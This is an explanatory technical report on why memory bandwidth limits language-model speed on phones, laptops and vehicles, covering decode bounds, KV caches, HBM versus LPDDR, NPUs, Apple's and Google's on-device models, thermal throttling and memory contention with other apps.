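# Running AI models on phones, PCs and vehicles without high-bandwidth memory

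## How memory limits the speed of a model on a device

Inference means running an AI model to produce an output, after training has set the model's internal numbers. Most inference happens in data centers, on accelerators (processors specialized for neural-network arithmetic) with high-bandwidth memory, or HBM, packaged beside them. Phones, laptops and cars can also run models, but they use LPDDR, a slower, low-power kind of memory, and smaller or compressed models that fit in it. For the language models behind chatbots, how fast a device writes an answer depends mostly on how fast its processor can read that memory. It depends less on how fast the processor can calculate, which is the figure chip makers tend to advertise.

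### Prefill and decode

A language model consists largely of weights (or parameters), which are numbers set during training. A 7-billion-parameter model has seven billion of them. The model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and it responds to a prompt in two stages. In prefill, it processes all the prompt's tokens together. In decode, it generates the answer one token at a time. Each token depends on those before it, so the model normally can't start a token until it has finished the previous one.

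During prefill, the processor fetches a block of weights from memory and applies it to every token of the prompt, so each fetch supports a lot of arithmetic. Decode uses the same weights, but the processor applies each block to only one token. It has to fetch the block again for the next token because the full set of weights is far too large for the small, fast memory on the processor itself. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, therefore class prefill as compute-bound and decode as memory-bound, since the arithmetic units are idle for most of decode.

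During decode, each weight takes part in two operations per token, one multiplication and one addition, as *LazyWeights* (2026) notes. A 16-bit weight occupies two bytes, so decode performs about one operation per byte read, a figure that *RooflineBench* (2026) also derives. A 4-bit weight occupies half a byte, which raises the figure to four. *Pipeline-Native Transformers* (2026) compares this with a modern desktop or server CPU, which performs roughly a trillion operations a second and reads about 50 gigabytes a second from main memory. Keeping such a CPU busy takes about 20 operations per byte, five times what decode with 4-bit weights provides. For NVIDIA's H200, a data-center accelerator, the equivalent figure is about 410 operations per byte, based on the 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second (dense, meaning that no skipped zeros inflate the count) and 4.8 terabytes a second of memory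 bandwidth listed in SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H200 SXM*.

In the roofline model, a task's attainable speed is the smaller of two quantities: the processor's peak arithmetic rate, and its memory bandwidth multiplied by the number of operations the task performs per byte of data it moves to or from memory. Memory bandwidth limits decode for a single user on practically every current processor.

### The bound and how close real hardware comes

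If every token requires one reading of the weights, a ceiling on speed follows directly:

**tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token**

Semiconductor Engineering's *LPDDR Memory Is Key For On-Device AI Performance*, an article that promotes the chip firm Rambus's memory controllers, calculates this limit for Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. At 4 bits per weight, the model takes up 3.5 gigabytes. LPDDR5X, a recent generation of mobile memory, supplies 68 gigabytes a second in the usual phone arrangement, which limits the model to about 19 tokens a second (68 divided by 3.5). On an H200, for which NVIDIA specifies 4.8 terabytes a second, the limit is about 1,370 tokens a second, roughly 70 times higher, entirely because of the faster memory.

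Nineteen tokens a second is faster than most people read, so the device is fast enough for short replies. The wait is longer with reasoning models, which write many tokens of intermediate "thinking" before the visible answer. Two thousand tokens of thinking would take the device at least 105 seconds.

Chips with slower memory tend to get closer to the maximum speed their bandwidth allows. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (Chen, 2026) timed single-user decode for three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on four NVIDIA processors. With one of the models and a 2,048-token context, the L4, at 300 gigabytes a second, reached about 81% of that maximum, while the H100, at 3,350 gigabytes a second, reached 27%. Chen suspected that the host CPU was causing delays because it must launch every small piece of work separately, and on a fast chip those launches take up a large share of the time.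 Recording the whole sequence of launches once and replaying it made the H100 about 26% faster and the L4 only 3% faster, which supports the explanation but leaves most of the H100's shortfall in place. One user of an H200 would therefore probably get well under 1,370 tokens a second, making the practical gap to a phone less than 70-fold.

Phones behave more like the L4. In *Is Your NPU Ready for LLMs?*, Cai, Tian and colleagues (2026) measured 57 to 60 gigabytes a second of usable bandwidth on the CPU and graphics processor of a Xiaomi 15. Qwen2.5 7B, the model they tested, has about 7.6 billion weights, which take up 3.8 gigabytes at 4 bits, so this bandwidth limits it to 15 to 16 tokens a second. It reached 13.2 on the CPU. NVIDIA's Orin Nano Super, a compact board, did worse, with the software in *LazyWeights* using between 40 and 64% of the available bandwidth.

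This assumes that the model fits in memory. If it does not, the device has to read the rest from storage for each token, and storage speed becomes the limit. At 4 gigabytes a second, a typical rate for a flash card, the 3.5-gigabyte model would produce roughly one token a second if all of it had to be read from storage.

### Long contexts

The weights are not all that decode reads. For every token of the prompt and of the answer so far, the model keeps a set of intermediate numbers, called keys and values, and it consults all of them when it writes the next token. Patel and Singh give the size of this KV cache for one user, at 16 bits per number, as:

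**cache bytes = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × tokens × 2**

The key-value cache stores a key and a value for each token in every layer and key-value head. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers, 8 key-value heads and a head dimension of 128, so at 2 bytes per number it needs about 131 kilobytes per token (2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes). The cache takes up 0.54 gigabytes for a conversation of 4,096 tokens and 16.8 gigabytes for one of 128,000, which is more than four times the size of the model's weights at 4 bits.

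Llama 2 7B, the model in the worked example, is an older design whose attention heads do not share keys and values, so its cache reaches 2.1 gigabytes at 4,096 tokens. Adding that to the 3.5 gigabytes of weights lowers the phone's maximum speed from 19 tokens a second to 12. Newer models share or compress keys and values largely for this reason. Even with these models, a device slows down as the text gets longer, and it may run out of memory.

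### How HBM and LPDDR differ

HBM and LPDDR are both DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, and they transfer data at similar speeds per wire. HBM has more bandwidth almost entirely because it has more wires. The HBM4 standard from JEDEC, the industry's standards body, allows up to 8 gigabits a second on each of 2,048 data wires, or 2 terabytes a second from one stack of chips. LPDDR5X carries slightly more on each wire, 8.5 gigabits a second, but the phone arrangement above has only 64 of them.

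High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is hard to make. *Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025) describes how manufacturers stack 8 or 12 DRAM dies on a base die and connect them through vertical channels etched in the silicon. A stack of HBM3E, the generation before HBM4, needs over a thousand wires to the neighboring processor. These are too dense for a circuit board or an ordinary chip package, so the stack and processor sit side by side on an additional layer called an interposer. The stack has to touch the edge of the processor, and normally only two of the four edges are free for memory. The vertical channels also take up space, so SK Hynix's DDR4 stores 85% more bits per square millimeter than its HBM3. Stacking also compounds defects. If each layer bonds correctly 99% of the time, only about 92% of eight-layer stacks have no bonding defects.

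LPDDR avoids most of this. Laptop makers solder it to the main board close to the processor (heise online, *Mobile HBM*), and in phones it often sits directly on top of the processor (SemiWiki, *DDR vs. LPDDR vs. HBM*). Neither arrangement needs an interposer.

Despite its name, low-power memory (LPDDR) takes more energy than HBM to read data, but it draws much less power when idle. *MemExplorer* (Wu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) puts the energy of reading one bit at about 3 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for HBM3E and 5 for LPDDR5X. Reading a 3.5-gigabyte model once therefore takes about 0.08 joules from HBM and 0.14 from LPDDR. When nothing is being read, HBM3E draws 50 to 100 milliwatts per gigabyte and LPDDR5X under 8, so 16 gigabytes would draw 0.8 to 1.6 watts as HBM and about 0.12 watts as LPDDR. This background power is negligible for an accelerator that works around the clock,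 but it matters for a phone, which is idle most of the day. HBM also has a higher peak power. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) estimates 40 watts for one HBM4 stack and 3 for a 16-gigabyte LPDDR5 module, and calls HBM infeasible on mobile devices.

Cost has also favored conventional memory over HBM. Ma and Patterson report that the price of a gigabyte of HBM rose 35% between 2023 and 2025, while ordinary DDR4 memory fell to about half its 2022 price. ABI Research's *Technology Evolution and Market Dynamics* estimates that a proposed mobile version of HBM would cost four to six times as much as LPDDR. The 2026 memory shortage has disrupted such ratios, however, and TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* (2026) found HBM selling at close to the price of conventional DRAM.

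### Batching

A data center has a remedy for the memory limit that a personal device lacks. When many users are waiting for their next token from the same model, the server can fetch each block of weights once and apply it to all of them. This is batching, and it makes decode look more like prefill. With *N* users the bound becomes:

**total tokens per second ≤ N × bandwidth ÷ (weights + N × cache per user)**

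Llama 3 8B at 4 bits has 4 gigabytes of weights and needs 0.54 gigabytes of cache per user. On one H200, a single user could get at most about 1,060 tokens a second. Sixty-four users could get about 125 each, or 8,000 in total, and each would still see text appear several times faster than on a phone. Serving 64 users together cuts memory traffic per token from 4.5 gigabytes to 0.6, which also reduces the energy per token.

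The gain has a limit, because each conversation has its own cache and the server must read all of them. In this example the total could not exceed about 8,900 tokens a second with any number of users, though shorter conversations would raise that limit. Even so, large batches can make arithmetic speed matter again. Karfakis, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *TokenJoule*, modeled 144 accelerators serving DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model. Doubling the arithmetic rate cut energy per token by 31%, compared with 26% for doubling the memory bandwidth, because faster arithmetic allowed larger batches at an acceptable delay.

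A phone normally serves one person who makes one request at a time, so it has nothing to batch, as *MNN-AECS* (2025) observes. The same is true of a robot or a car that waits on a single stream of output. Speculative decoding recovers part of the benefit of batching by having a small draft model guess several tokens ahead, which the main model then checks in one pass over its weights. Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *On-Device LLMs in 2026* reports a speedup of two to three times. Memory bandwidth still limits how many passes the main model can make per second, but each pass can produce more than one token when the guesses are correct.

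### Storing and reading fewer bytes

Because the hardware fixes the bandwidth, the designer of an on-device model can only reduce the number of bytes read per token. Quantization does this by storing each weight in fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 4 shrinks a 7-billion-parameter model from 14 gigabytes to 3.5 and cuts the data read per token by the same factor. Methods such as GPTQ and AWQ quantize a trained model with little loss of accuracy. GPTQ compensates for rounding errors, and AWQ protects the small share of weights that matter most.

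How much time compression saves depends on how efficiently the software uses the compressed weights. Chen ran one model on the L4 at 16 bits and got a token every 62 milliseconds. Three 4-bit packages took 59, 45 and 17 milliseconds per token. Only the last came near the fourfold speedup expected from using a quarter as many bits.

Distillation trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, which makes the small model more capable than its size would otherwise allow. The small model has fewer weights to store and read because it is small, not because distillation compresses anything. Smaller size alone makes a model much faster. On the CPU of a OnePlus 15 phone, Cai and colleagues measured 72 tokens a second from a 1-billion-parameter model and 14 from the 7-billion-parameter one.

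Mixture-of-experts models read only some of their stored weights for each token, because they divide much of the network into "experts" and send each token through only a few of them. Mixtral 8×7B, an early open example, stores 46.7 billion weights but uses 12.9 billion, called its active parameters, for any one token. At 4 bits per weight, it stores 23.4 gigabytes and reads about 6.5 gigabytes per token. The design suits a machine with plenty of slow memory and one user, but works poorly on a phone, where all the experts have to stay quickly accessible and the operating system often leaves less than 4 gigabytes of memory free. In a data center, the saving in reads is partly lost because tokens from different users in a batch go through different experts.

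The table applies the bound to these cases for a single user. It includes only the weights, except in the last row, which also includes a long context.

| Model | Stored | Read per token | Ceiling on LPDDR5X (68 GB/s) | Ceiling on H200 (4.8 TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, 16-bit | 14 GB | 14 GB | 4.9 tokens/s | 343 tokens/s |
| 7B, 4-bit | 3.5 GB | 3.5 GB | 19 tokens/s | 1,370 tokens/s |
| 1B, 4-bit | 0.5 GB | 0.5 GB | 136 tokens/s | 9,600 tokens/s |
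| Mixtral 8×7B, 4-bit | 23.4 GB | 6.45 GB | 10.5 tokens/s | 744 tokens/s |
| Llama 3 8B, 4-bit, with 128,000 tokens of context | 21.2 GB | 21.2 GB | 3.2 tokens/s | 226 tokens/s |

### What an NPU adds

Recent phone and laptop chips include an NPU, or neural processing unit, a block built for neural-network arithmetic. Makers rate it in TOPS, trillions of operations a second, but the figure means little unless they also state the number format and whether the rate is dense or sparse. For example, NVIDIA lists the H200 at 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which is the sparse rate and twice the dense one. The NPU shares its memory with the device's CPU and graphics processor, so a higher TOPS rating does not mean more memory bandwidth.

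On the Xiaomi 15, Cai and colleagues measured about 16 TOPS from the NPU with dense 8-bit integers and under 0.4 from the CPU. But the NPU's ordinary path to main memory carried only 40 gigabytes a second, less than the CPU's. A faster route goes through a small on-chip store, but programmers find it hard to keep full. Dividing each processor's arithmetic rate by its main-memory bandwidth gives the number of operations per byte it needs to stay busy, which is about 400 for the NPU and 7 for the CPU. Decoding with 4-bit weights uses only four operations per byte, so the CPU already has nearly the right balance of arithmetic and bandwidth, and the NPU's extra capacity goes unused.

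That capacity speeds up prefill much more than decode. With the 7B model on the OnePlus 15, the best NPU software processed 1,411 prompt tokens a second, compared with 58.6 for the best CPU software, and used less than a tenth of the energy per token. In decode, the NPU produced 16.8 tokens a second and the CPU 14.3, for about the same energy. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, Qualcomm's NPU software was slower in decode than the CPU, at 23 tokens a second compared with 56, and used over three times the energy. In the 7B test, the NPU software also rounded the model's intermediate values as well as its weights, which made the model's text predictions measurably worse.

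In *When NPUs Are Not Always Faster*, Li, Qi and Chen (2026) found the reverse pattern on a slightly older Qualcomm chip. The CPU was up to 1.6 times as fast as the NPU in prefill, the NPU was only 1.05 to 1.2 times as fast as the CPU in decode, and running everything on the NPU drained the battery 22 to 51% faster. Software explains most of the disagreement. Li and colleagues used llama.cpp, a popular open-source program. Cai and colleagues inspected its code and found that it multiplied matrices on the NPU's vector unit and left idle the matrix unit, which is about 24 times as fast. Neither team found an NPU advantage in decode close to what its TOPS would suggest.

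How much the NPU helps a phone user depends on the task. At the OnePlus rates for the 7B model, the CPU takes 17 seconds to read a 1,000-token document, and the NPU takes under one second. Writing a 200-token summary then takes 14 seconds on the CPU and 12 on the NPU. A chip with twice the TOPS and the same memory would barely shorten the writing time.

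## Phones and the small language models built into them

Apple and Google each build a small language model into their phone software that system features and other companies' apps can use. Slow memory has kept these models small. Patel and Singh put the practical limit for flagship phones in 2026 at roughly 4 billion parameters stored at 4 bits each, or 2 gigabytes. Apple and Google now store more parameters than that on the phone, while keeping the number they use for each token about the same.

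### Apple's models

In June 2026 Apple introduced the third generation of its Foundation Models, two of which run on the device. AFM 3 Core has 3 billion parameters and uses all of them for every token. AFM 3 Core Advanced stores 20 billion and activates between 1 and 4 billion, depending on the task. Apple developed the family with Google. DeepLearning.AI's *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices* says Apple distilled the models from Google's Gemini models but does not specify which ones.

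Apple compresses the models with quantization-aware training, which simulates the rounding errors of compression as the model learns, so that the weights adjust to them. The June post gives no bit width, but for the previous 3-billion-parameter model, the *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models Tech Report 2025* (2025) specifies 2 bits. Patel and Singh dispute that figure and describe a less uniform low-bit scheme. The disagreement may be small, since DeepLearning.AI's *Apple Sharpens Its GenAI Profile* reports 2 bits for most weights and 4 for the embedding layer, which turns tokens into numbers. At 2 bits, 3 billion weights take up about 0.75 gigabytes, so memory that supplies 68 gigabytes a second would allow at most 90 tokens a second.

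Core Advanced has 20 billion weights, which take up 10 gigabytes at 4 bits each and 5 gigabytes even at 2 bits, too much to fit in a phone's working memory beside other apps. The phone therefore keeps the full model in flash storage and copies only part of it into memory. An ordinary mixture-of-experts model selects new experts for every token, and flash is too slow to load them that often. In Core Advanced, a small, dense part of the model processes the prompt and selects a set of experts, then updates the selection only occasionally during the answer. The phone loads the selected experts and joins them to a large block of shared weights that stays in memory. Between selections, the combined model works like a normal dense model.

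Four billion weights at 4 bits take up 2 gigabytes, which flash storage at 4 gigabytes a second would deliver in roughly half a second. A user would hardly notice that delay once per answer, but the model would be far too slow if it came with every token. The real delay should be shorter because the shared weights are already loaded. Independent developers are trying a related approach with public models. *Paging the Experts* (2026) describes Routide, software that loads the experts of an existing mixture-of-experts model from an iPhone's storage. The drawback is that the weights take up storage space. *Apple Intelligence now requires almost double the iPhone storage on latest models* (Christoffel, 2026) reports that the AI features in iOS 27, released in September 2026, need up to 14 gigabytes on newer iPhones, up from 8.

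Apple uses Core Advanced for more expressive Siri voices and more accurate dictation, both with only 1 billion active parameters. Apple's human graders preferred the new dictation in 44.7% of comparisons and the old in 17.6%. They rated the new voices 4.15 out of 5 and the existing ones 3.87. Graders also preferred the smaller Core model on 45.6% of text prompts and its predecessor on 23.3%.

Harder requests go to Private Cloud Compute, a server system that Apple designed so that nobody, including Apple, can store or see a user's data. It handles image generation, complex reasoning and tasks in which the model operates other software. Apple sets daily limits on some of these features because they depend on large server models (Apple, 2026). Call Context, which might find a booking code in the user's mail during a call to an airline, runs entirely on the phone. So do the search index and the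 catalog of app functions that Siri draws on, according to Apple's Siri announcement.

Although Google helped build the models, they run only on the device and on Private Cloud Compute, and Apple does not send these requests to Google's Gemini service. Most of the server models use Apple's own chips, but the most capable, AFM 3 Cloud Pro, runs on NVIDIA processors in Google's data centers, where Apple has extended Private Cloud Compute. Siri's most demanding work therefore still depends on data-center accelerators. Apple did not say in its June announcements what share of requests the phone handles alone.

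### Google's models

Gemini Nano 4, the newest version of Google's on-device model for Android, comes in two sizes derived from Google's open-weight Gemma 4 models. 9to5Google's *Google previews Gemini Nano 4 for Android AICore, coming this year* (2026) lists them as Nano 4 Fast, built on Gemma 4 E2B, and Nano 4 Full, built on E4B. The "E" stands for "effective" parameters. According to the Gemma Team's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), E2B has 2.3 billion effective parameters out of 5 billion total, and E4B has 4.5 billion out of 8 billion.

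Most of the difference is per-layer embeddings. An ordinary language model looks up a token's embedding once, at the start. These models also have a separate table for every layer, with an entry for each of the 262,000 tokens in the vocabulary. The tables are large, but the phone reads only one short entry from each table per token. Like Apple's flash-stored experts, they let the phone store far more weights than it reads per token.

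They also complicate any statement of the models' size. Android Authority's *I tested Google’s upcoming Gemini Nano 4* (2026) gives 4.2 gigabytes for E2B and 5.9 for E4B, but Google's own memory tables have lower figures:

| | E2B | E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Android Authority's figure | 4.2 GB | 5.9 GB |
| Google, standard 4-bit version | 2.9 GB | 4.5 GB |
| Google, mobile version | 1.1 GB | 2.5 GB |
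| Google, mobile version, text only | 0.84 GB | 2.2 GB |
| *Gemma 4 Technical Report*, mobile version, text only | 0.8 GB | 2.3 GB |

The middle three rows come from Google's developer documentation. The mobile versions mix 2-bit and 4-bit weights, and Google used quantization-aware training to limit the loss of quality. Their listed sizes also appear to leave out the per-layer tables, because the technical report gives E2B's uncompressed size as 4.6 gigabytes, which is only enough for 2.3 billion parameters at 2 bytes each. Android Authority's figures may include the tables and the parts that process images and sound. The smaller figures are better for estimating speed because they are closer to the amount of data the phone reads for each token. At 68 gigabytes a second, the text-only versions of E2B and E4B could produce at most 81 and 31 tokens a second. E2B would then be 2.6 times as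 fast as E4B, which is close to the three times that Google states.

Google also shrank the key-value cache. For 32,000 tokens, E2B needs 0.05 gigabytes at 8 bits per number, while Llama 3 8B would need about 2 gigabytes at the same precision. Each Gemma 4 model also comes with a small draft model for speculative decoding. Google says the combined improvements give up to four times the speed of the previous Nano with up to 60% less battery use.

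In Google's tests, E2B roughly matches Gemma 3 27B, an earlier model more than ten times its effective size. E2B scored lower on MMLU Pro, a test of academic knowledge (60.0% against 67.6%), but higher on a 2026 mathematics competition (37.5% against 20.8%). It produced these scores in a mode that writes out intermediate reasoning first, which takes a lot of computation for a phone. On a hard set of long tasks carried out through a computer's command line, E2B solved only 3%, while Gemma 4 31B solved 36%. A much larger Stanford test examined how many everyday questions such models can answer.

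Google uses its on-device models mostly for short tasks, such as suggesting replies, summarizing calls and finding information relevant to what is on the screen. Android Authority's *Google's latest Pixel AI push keeps your data on your phone* (2026) also describes a Google demonstration in which an offline Pixel 10 transcribed lectures, identified plants in photos and controlled smart-home devices. Google's flagship Gemini models are far too large for a phone and run in its data centers.

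### Why the newest features need 12 gigabytes

Apple requires at least 12 gigabytes of memory for Core Advanced, and Google requires the same for Gemini Intelligence, its newest set of Android AI features. Until 2026, 8 gigabytes was enough for all of Apple's AI features. Now only the new voices and dictation need more, according to MacRumors' *iPhone 17's 8GB Limit Costs It These Two Siri AI Features* (2026). An iPhone 15 Pro can still use the rest of the new Siri, partly through servers.

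Android Authority's *Why I’d never buy an Android phone with 8GB RAM in 2026* gives the usual explanation, that a model has to stay in memory to respond quickly. Loading 4 or 5 gigabytes on demand would take too long, so a 12-gigabyte phone that keeps such a model loaded has only about 7 gigabytes left for everything else. An 8-gigabyte phone would have 3 or 4, and the operating system needs some of that.

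This accounts for only part of the 12-gigabyte requirement. Google's mobile version of E4B takes up 2.5 gigabytes, and the active part of Apple's larger model would take up 2 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight. Either could fit on an 8-gigabyte phone if the user had few other apps open. The companies seem to have left room for a growing cache, other models and apps that users expect to stay open in the background. Neither company has published a breakdown.

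Android phones must also meet more than a memory requirement to qualify for Gemini Intelligence. Assodigitale's *Gemini Nano 4, Google indica i primi sette smartphone compatibili* (2026) lists Google's other conditions: Nano version 3 or later, an approved high-end processor, certain security features, five operating-system upgrades and six years of security updates. Samsung's Galaxy S26 has 12 gigabytes of memory and Nano version 3, but as of August 2026 Google's documentation had not confirmed that it would get Gemini Intelligence. Google's Pixel 9 phones were limited to Nano version 2, and Android Authority's *Gemini Intelligence exposes the problem with Google's 7-year Pixel promise* notes that Google had not explained whether the reason was technical or commercial.

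### How many phones qualify

Available counts suggest that only a small share of phones can run the newest features. Neither company's announcements give the share of phones, sold or in use, that have 12 gigabytes of memory. In July 2026, MacRumors counted three current iPhones with enough memory, all less than a year old: the iPhone 17 Pro, the 17 Pro Max and the iPhone Air. The standard iPhone 17, from the same generation, has 8 gigabytes. *Want Google's smartest Gemini features?* (Keverenge, 2026) reported seven phones on Google's list for Nano 4 in late August: four Pixel 11 models and three Samsung foldables.

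Older versions of Nano reach more people. Google (2026) reported in April that Gemini Nano was available on over 140 million devices, a few percent of the several billion smartphones in use worldwide. Many of those devices are too old for Gemini Intelligence. There are certainly more phones with 12 gigabytes of memory than phones that qualify, since many Android phones have the memory but lack Google's approval. The share that qualifies should rise as people replace their phones, though record memory prices make replacing them harder. Access also depends on location. Apple's new features are unavailable in China pending regulatory approval, and iPhones in the European Union did not get the new Siri at launch.

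### Speed and heat under sustained load

A qualifying phone can run a model quickly for a short time, but it has no fan. When the processor gets hot, the phone lowers its clock speed to protect the hardware and the user's hand. In *LLM Inference at the Edge*, Tummalapalli, Pal and colleagues measured this effect in March 2026. They ran Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a small open-weight model, at 4 bits on an iPhone 16 Pro, a Samsung Galaxy S24 Ultra, a Raspberry Pi 5 (a small single-board computer) with a Hailo-10H NPU, and a laptop with an NVIDIA RTX 4050 graphics processor.

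The researchers gave each device the same 258-token prompt, which asked for a long essay on consciousness, 20 times with one second between runs. They loaded the model beforehand, let the device settle at a room temperature of about 22°C and fixed the software's settings so that a device wrote nearly the same answer each time. Any change in speed between runs therefore came from the device. The laptop ran on battery power, which limited its graphics processor to about 34 of a possible 75 watts.

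| Device | Best speed (tokens/s) | Sustained speed (tokens/s) | Power | Energy per token | Battery used in 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone 16 Pro | 40.5 | 23.7 | not available | not available | 5% |
| Galaxy S24 Ultra | 12.2 | 10.4 | 1.5 W | 0.14 J | 7% |
| Raspberry Pi 5 with Hailo-10H | 6.9 | 6.9 | 1.9 W | 0.27 J | no battery reading |
| Laptop with RTX 4050 | 138.9 | 131.7 | 34 W | 0.26 J | 12% |

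The iPhone slowed down after two runs, or about 45 seconds of generating text. Runs 3 to 16 averaged 25.0 tokens a second, 38% below its best speed. After about nine minutes, iOS reported its "hot" state, and the phone held steady at 23.7 tokens a second, 41.5% below its best, for the last four runs. The one-second pauses were too short for the phone to cool.

The Galaxy lost less speed than the iPhone, but this doesn't show that it cools better, because it was slow to begin with. Its sustained speed was 15% below its best, and its last run was 22% below. In earlier runs, Android had forced the graphics processor down to its minimum frequency, so the researchers kept the screen off and had the phone process the prompt in small pieces. With these settings, it took 91 seconds to process the prompt and 60 to write the answer. The researchers acknowledge that such slow prompt processing points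 to a software problem. The writing speed was low, too. A 1.5-billion-parameter model at 4 bits takes up about 0.75 gigabytes, so a memory bandwidth of 68 gigabytes a second would allow around 90 tokens a second, over seven times what the Galaxy achieved.

Neither of the other two devices overheated. The Hailo chip's speed varied by only 0.04% between runs, but at 6.9 tokens a second, a 500-token reply takes 72 seconds. Hailo rates the chip at 40 TOPS, and the researchers attribute the low speed to the memory attached to it. The measured speed matches Hailo's published figure for this model. The laptop was 5.6 times as fast as the hot iPhone, but it used 12% of its battery in under six minutes, according to the paper's timings. At that rate, the battery would last about 45 minutes, though the researchers estimate two to three hours.

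The energy figures are not directly comparable. The laptop's figure covers only the graphics processor, and the Galaxy's comes from the phone's battery gauge with the screen off. The Raspberry Pi's is probably too low, since 1.9 watts under load is less than the 3.5 watts the paper lists for the same board when idle. iOS does not let apps measure power. Tummalapalli and colleagues tested only one unit of each device, with different software on each, and ran the model on the phones' graphics processors rather than their NPUs. The results show what an app developer could get from these phones, and better software could raise the speeds considerably.

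### Competition with other apps

Moving the model to the NPU frees the phone's other processors, but all of them still share one memory. For *Inference in the Shadows*, a paper presented at the OSDI systems conference in July 2026, Xin, Shi and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B at 4 bits on the NPU of a OnePlus 13 while scrolling through 25 popular apps, one at a time. The share of frames that visibly stuttered rose by 153% across the apps and almost 18-fold in Discord, a messaging app. The model lost only 1.0% of its speed in prefill and 1.6% in decode.

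Stutter was rare to begin with, so these multiples make the effect sound more noticeable than it would be on many phones. The phone's scores on standard processor and graphics benchmarks are stronger evidence of a slowdown. They fell by 37 to 50% with the model running, to the level of phones two or three years older.

Xin and colleagues found by elimination that the cause was the NPU taking memory bandwidth that the apps needed. The CPU spent 3.8 times as many cycles waiting for memory as before, and the graphics processor's waits rose 3.1-fold. The processors were no busier, their clock speeds had not dropped, and their caches (small stores of recently used data) missed no more often.

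Phone chips give the NPU's memory requests high priority. Manufacturers introduced this rule for video recording, in which the NPU helps process each frame. At 60 frames a second, it has less than 16 milliseconds per frame, and a delay would lose the frame. A language model writing a summary in the background has no such deadline, but the hardware can't distinguish the two kinds of work, so both get high priority. In the software for Qualcomm's Snapdragon 8 Elite, Xin and colleagues found that the NPU has the same top priority as the display, and that the system's bandwidth monitor doesn't cover it. The control that adjusts memory speed takes about 64 milliseconds to respond, while an app on a 120-hertz screen has 8.3 milliseconds to draw each frame. MediaTek's Dimensity 9400 also exempts its NPU from the limits that slow other processors when the chip is hot.

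The researchers' remedy, Sereno, uses speculative decoding and needs no new hardware. An NPU normally can't stop partway through a task, but the draft model predicts tokens in many short steps, and the software can pause between them. Sereno times each step. If one takes longer than expected, other apps are probably competing for memory, so Sereno pauses until they have finished. Compared with the ordinary NPU software, Sereno reduced stutter by 58.5% on average and made the model 26.4% faster. The speed gain comes from speculative decoding, and pausing for other apps makes Sereno about 6% slower than speculative decoding alone.

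A smaller model than Llama 3.1 8B would probably not prevent the problem. It reads fewer bytes for each token but generates tokens faster, so it can still use most of the bandwidth while it runs, though it finishes sooner.

### What a phone can sustain

Phones are well suited to short bursts of work. The iPhone in the March test wrote about 1,600 tokens before it slowed down, enough for eight 200-token summaries. At the rate it used its battery, 100 such summaries spread over a day would take about 6% of a charge. Phones are even better suited to tasks that require a lot of reading and little writing, because an NPU can process a long prompt quickly and with little energy. Most of the features that Apple and Google run on the phone are of this kind.

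Phones are less suited to running a model continuously. The hot iPhone could write about 85,000 tokens an hour, but doing so would drain its battery in under four hours. Tummalapalli and colleagues rate it suitable for 5 to 10 long requests an hour and unsuitable for more than 20. An assistant that constantly monitors messages and acts on them could easily make more requests than that, and it would also slow down whatever app the user had open.

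Larger models reach these limits sooner. The text-only version of Gemma 4 E4B takes up about three times as many bytes as the model in the test. If speed falls in proportion, a hot iPhone would generate about 8 tokens a second, and 2,000 tokens of reasoning would take over four minutes before the answer began. Plugging the phone in removes the battery limit but not the heat. The iPhone test lasted 11 minutes, too short to show what speed a phone would sustain while charging overnight.

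## Laptops and desktops that run larger open models

A laptop or desktop can run a larger model than a phone, and for longer, because it has a fan, more memory and often wall power. The size of the model it can run depends mainly on its memory. The mass-market "AI PC" has about 16 gigabytes and comes with small built-in models much like a phone's. Some much more expensive machines have 128 gigabytes or more, enough to run open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download and run) with over 100 billion parameters.

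### The AI PC

In 2024 Microsoft set a hardware standard for Copilot+ PCs, Windows laptops that run AI features locally. Microsoft's *Minimum system requirements* lists an approved processor with an NPU of at least 40 TOPS, 16 gigabytes of DDR5 or LPDDR5 memory, and 256 gigabytes of storage. The page does not specify the number format behind the 40 TOPS or whether the rate is dense or sparse. The figure probably refers to 8-bit integers, since many NPUs support only low-precision integer arithmetic, according to Microsoft's developer guide.

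The standard sets no minimum for memory bandwidth, which limits how fast a model generates text. A typical thin laptop has 128 memory wires, twice as many as a phone. With LPDDR5X, they carry about 136 gigabytes a second, so a 7-billion-parameter model at 4 bits can generate at most 39 tokens a second. A 27-billion-parameter model, also at 4 bits, would take up at least 13.5 of the 16 gigabytes of memory and leave too little for Windows.

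The built-in models are therefore small. Microsoft's *Windows Copilot+ AI components* describes Phi Silica, a language model for the NPU that summarizes text, rewrites it, and composes short passages. Other components generate images from text prompts, enlarge pictures, separate a subject from its background, and remove unwanted objects, filling the gap. Microsoft is replacing Phi Silica with Aion Instruct, which can also run on the graphics processor and sometimes on the CPU. In June 2026 Microsoft announced a companion model, Aion 1.0 Plan, which reasons through a task and operates other software.

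Microsoft does not appear to have published figures on NPU use, but the evidence suggests that people use it little. In October 2026, Windows Central's *Hello Hybrid intelligence PCs* reported that the last features exclusive to these PCs had come out over a year earlier. Outside developers have to write software specifically for the NPU and usually have to quantize their models first. Microsoft has also made the NPU less necessary. TechSpot's *Microsoft is now letting Nvidia GPUs run local AI features* (2026) reports that some features that once required it now run on NVIDIA graphics cards.

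The Copilot+ PC brand is disappearing. The head of Microsoft's Surface line confirmed in an interview for Windows Central's *The Copilot+ PC brand is dead* (2026) that new Surface computers meet the standard but no longer carry the name. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft quietly drops Copilot+ branding from its new laptops after two years* (2026) cites poor sales and notes that many ordinary processors now include a 40-TOPS NPU. The memory shortage has also made 16 gigabytes expensive, and Microsoft now sells some business laptops with 8 gigabytes, half of what its standard requires.

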